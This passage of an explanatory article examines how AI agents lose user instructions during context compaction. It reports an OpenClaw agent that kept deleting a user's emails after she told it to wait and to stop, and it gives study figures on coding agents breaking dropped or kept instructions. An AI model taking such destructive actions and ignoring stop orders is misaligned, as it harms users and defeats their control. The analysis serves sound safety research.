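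The agent started deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment that described trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

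According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. If so, the test inbox was probably too small to reveal the problem. The instruction would have stayed in the context window during every trial, so weeks of success showed only that the agent followed an instruction it could still read. More weeks on the same inbox would not have helped unless Yue had added enough email to trigger compaction or lowered the threshold for it. In the laboratory version, too, the agent deleted emails only after compaction.

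According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue afterwards asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," and admitted that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. It then wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before carrying it out. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass* adds that the rule banned bulk operations without approval. Text in this file survives compaction, but Yue had given her original instruction only in the chat.

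### What the case does and does not establish

In this case, an agent deleted emails after its user had told it to wait, and she couldn't stop it remotely, but the cause hasn't been established. The Daily Star and VelvetShark both state as fact that the summary omitted her instruction, but neither cites a log. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that nobody has published the session logs, a full transcript or an account from the developer.

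The agent's statement that it remembered is weak evidence against Yue's explanation. Her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could agree that she had given it even if the agent had not kept it. The agent may also have looked up the instruction, since OpenClaw stores the full conversation on disk.

The loss of an earlier instruction doesn't by itself explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those orders were new and OpenClaw's compaction leaves recent messages intact. The program may not have delivered her messages to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them and continued. According to Tom's Hardware, people who responded to Yue's account told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the word "stop" on its own, but all of her messages contained other words. If the messages never reached the model, a better memory would not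 have made it stop.

Yue's diagnosis is still the most plausible explanation for the first deletions, because the laboratory version produced the same behavior under similar conditions. The agent's commands also fit the diagnosis. They included a cutoff date and a list of emails to keep, so the agent had a detailed plan for the deletion but no longer acted on the condition Yue had attached.

### Instructions in real coding sessions

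Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of records. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected these records for *SWE-chat* (2026) from open-source developers who had agreed to publish logs of their work with coding agents. The logs cover almost 18,000 sessions, about 69 percent of them with Anthropic's Claude Code, and include what the user typed, what the agent replied and every tool it called.

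Salle and colleagues sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each conversation up to the compaction and listed the user's instructions that still applied, 269 in all. It then judged whether the next summary had kept each one. The researchers apparently did not rerun the compactions. They had the model judge the summaries already in the transcripts, and they say the sessions came from Claude Code, which they didn't use in their own experiments. The results therefore concern real users' instructions and the summaries that agents actually worked from.

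The summaries dropped 19 percent of the instructions, but the rate depended heavily on the type of instruction. Process instructions cover how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and scope exclusions cover what to leave alone. The table also shows how often agents later broke an instruction, counting only instructions that became relevant again.

| Type of instruction | Dropped from the summary | Broken after being dropped | Broken after being kept |
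|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% | none became relevant | 10 of 45 |
| Process instructions | 35.9% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| Scope exclusions | 36.8% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All types | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

Summaries dropped process instructions and scope exclusions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The direction of this difference is more certain than its size. Summaries dropped 14 of 39 process instructions and 6 of 96 descriptions, so a standard 95 percent interval for the ratio of those two rates runs from about 2 to 14. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second, stricter judge, the overall loss was 24.5 percent, but descriptions of what to build still had the lowest rate.

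The overall rate is much lower than the 83 percent of inserted rules that summaries lost in Wang and colleagues' tests. The agents in the coding sessions probably used stronger models than most of those tests. The instructions were also part of the work, and more than a third of them described the product itself, which an agent can partly reconstruct from its files.

It is less clear whether the losses did any harm. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Agents broke 29 percent of those that did and 19 percent of the kept ones, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28). The gap is wider for process instructions, but seven cases are too few to rely on, especially for one category picked out of several.

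An advantage of these records over news reports is that the researchers checked every instruction, including those whose loss no user had noticed. But Baumann and colleagues describe the developers as early adopters who may not be typical. The developers also supervised their agents actively, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure in 45.7 percent of turns. People who watch their agents less closely may repeat a lost instruction less often.

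### What developers' documentation promises

Whether a rule survives compaction depends largely on where the user put it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains what happens in Claude Code:

| Where the rule is | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| The project's main instruction file or the agent's memory file | Reloaded from disk |
| A rule file that applies only to certain other files | Gone until the agent opens a matching file |
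| The conversation | Only what the summary keeps |
| A hook (code that runs automatically at set points) | Unaffected |

The summary keeps the user's "requests and intent", along with technical concepts, files, errors, pending tasks and current work. The list has no separate heading for standing restrictions. Users can tell the program what to focus on, but they have to do so before the automatic process runs. Otherwise, the summary depends on what that process "guesses is important", as Anthropic puts it in a later version of the page.

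The main instruction file and the memory file act as a protected store with limits. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory file, so a rule further down may never reach the context window. Rule files that apply to particular files are more like the reminders tied to types of action. They return to the context window when the agent opens a matching file, but may not if the agent changes that file with a shell command. Shell commands make up more than 45 percent of agents' tool calls in Baumann and colleagues' data.

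A rule can also go missing without compaction. Claude Code can give part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that has its own context window and starts without the conversation history. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions, so a rule the user gave in the conversation reaches the subagent only if the main agent includes it. Baumann and colleagues found that the main agent used at least one subagent in 48 percent of Claude Code sessions.

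Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that developers who build their own agents on its models can also keep the most recent turns word for word, or write their own summarization prompt if the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". Keeping recent turns wouldn't protect instructions given at the start of a long session, the kind that summaries lose most often. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing old tool results instead of summarizing the whole conversation. Since most of the text in an inbox task comes from tools, this could free a lot of space without removing the user's instructions.

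OpenAI's standalone compaction command offers a stronger guarantee, because it returns all of the user's messages, followed by a single item that carries the rest of the conversation, according to *Compact conversation*. Yue's instruction would have survived this compaction, though a rule the agent had read in a document might not. When compaction runs automatically, developers may discard everything before the compaction item, according to OpenAI's guide. If they do, a user's rule survives only if the item contains it.

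OpenClaw summarizes older messages and keeps recent ones. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how the program first reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files. Documentation from the month of Yue's incident already mentions such a reminder, but nobody has shown whether it ran in her session. Like other protected stores, the memory files preserve an instruction only if the agent recognizes it as worth saving.

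Saving a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code's memory that the model treats instruction files as context, "not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook that runs before the tool does. A similar block on the delete command could have protected Yue's inbox.

### Forgotten or ignored?

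Published reports of other incidents add little evidence of lost instructions. The Daily Star mentions OpenClaw users who complained of losing days of context to compaction, but not what their agents did as a result. It also reports that software engineer Chris Boyd's agent sent over 500 unwanted messages, but doesn't attribute this to memory. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR remarks that the public material on many incidents contains very little information. So the lack of documented cases doesn't show that agents rarely lose instructions.

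Even a well-known case can be misclassified. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on Yue's case describes the agent as "ignoring a critical safety rule". Anyone counting incidents from such entries would record this one as disobedience, but Yue attributes it to forgetting.

When an agent breaks a rule after compaction, an outside reader usually sees only the action, which looks the same whether the summary lost the rule or kept it. In the coding sessions, 26 of the 33 instructions that agents broke were still in the summary, but in Shiyang Chen's tests, agents broke only rules that the summary had lost. A reader who knows nothing about the summary therefore can't safely assume either explanation.

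The most useful log would contain the exact text that the model received just before it acted. That text would show whether the agent had lost a rule given earlier in the conversation or still had the rule and failed to follow it. OpenClaw's documentation says that each summary is stored in the session's history file, so Yue's computer may have held the evidence to tell which happened. A log of when each message entered the context window would also show whether the model ever received her orders to stop.

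The model's written reasoning, which Baumann and colleagues' collection includes for more than 6,600 sessions, can also help show whether an agent forgot a rule. An agent that discusses a rule and then breaks it hasn't forgotten it, but one that doesn't mention the rule may have either lost it or overlooked it. Even if the rule was missing from the agent's summary, the agent might have broken it had it been there. To check, an investigator could put the rule back into the summary and run the same step many times, as Chen did in the laboratory.

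Outsiders often can't get these records. Claude Code notifies the user that it has compacted the conversation but doesn't show the summarization. OpenAI's compaction item is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so even the developer who receives it can't check whether it contains a particular rule. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs people use to run them, would have agents report each compaction as it happens. Agents wouldn't have to include the summary, so a log might show when a compaction took place but not what it removed.
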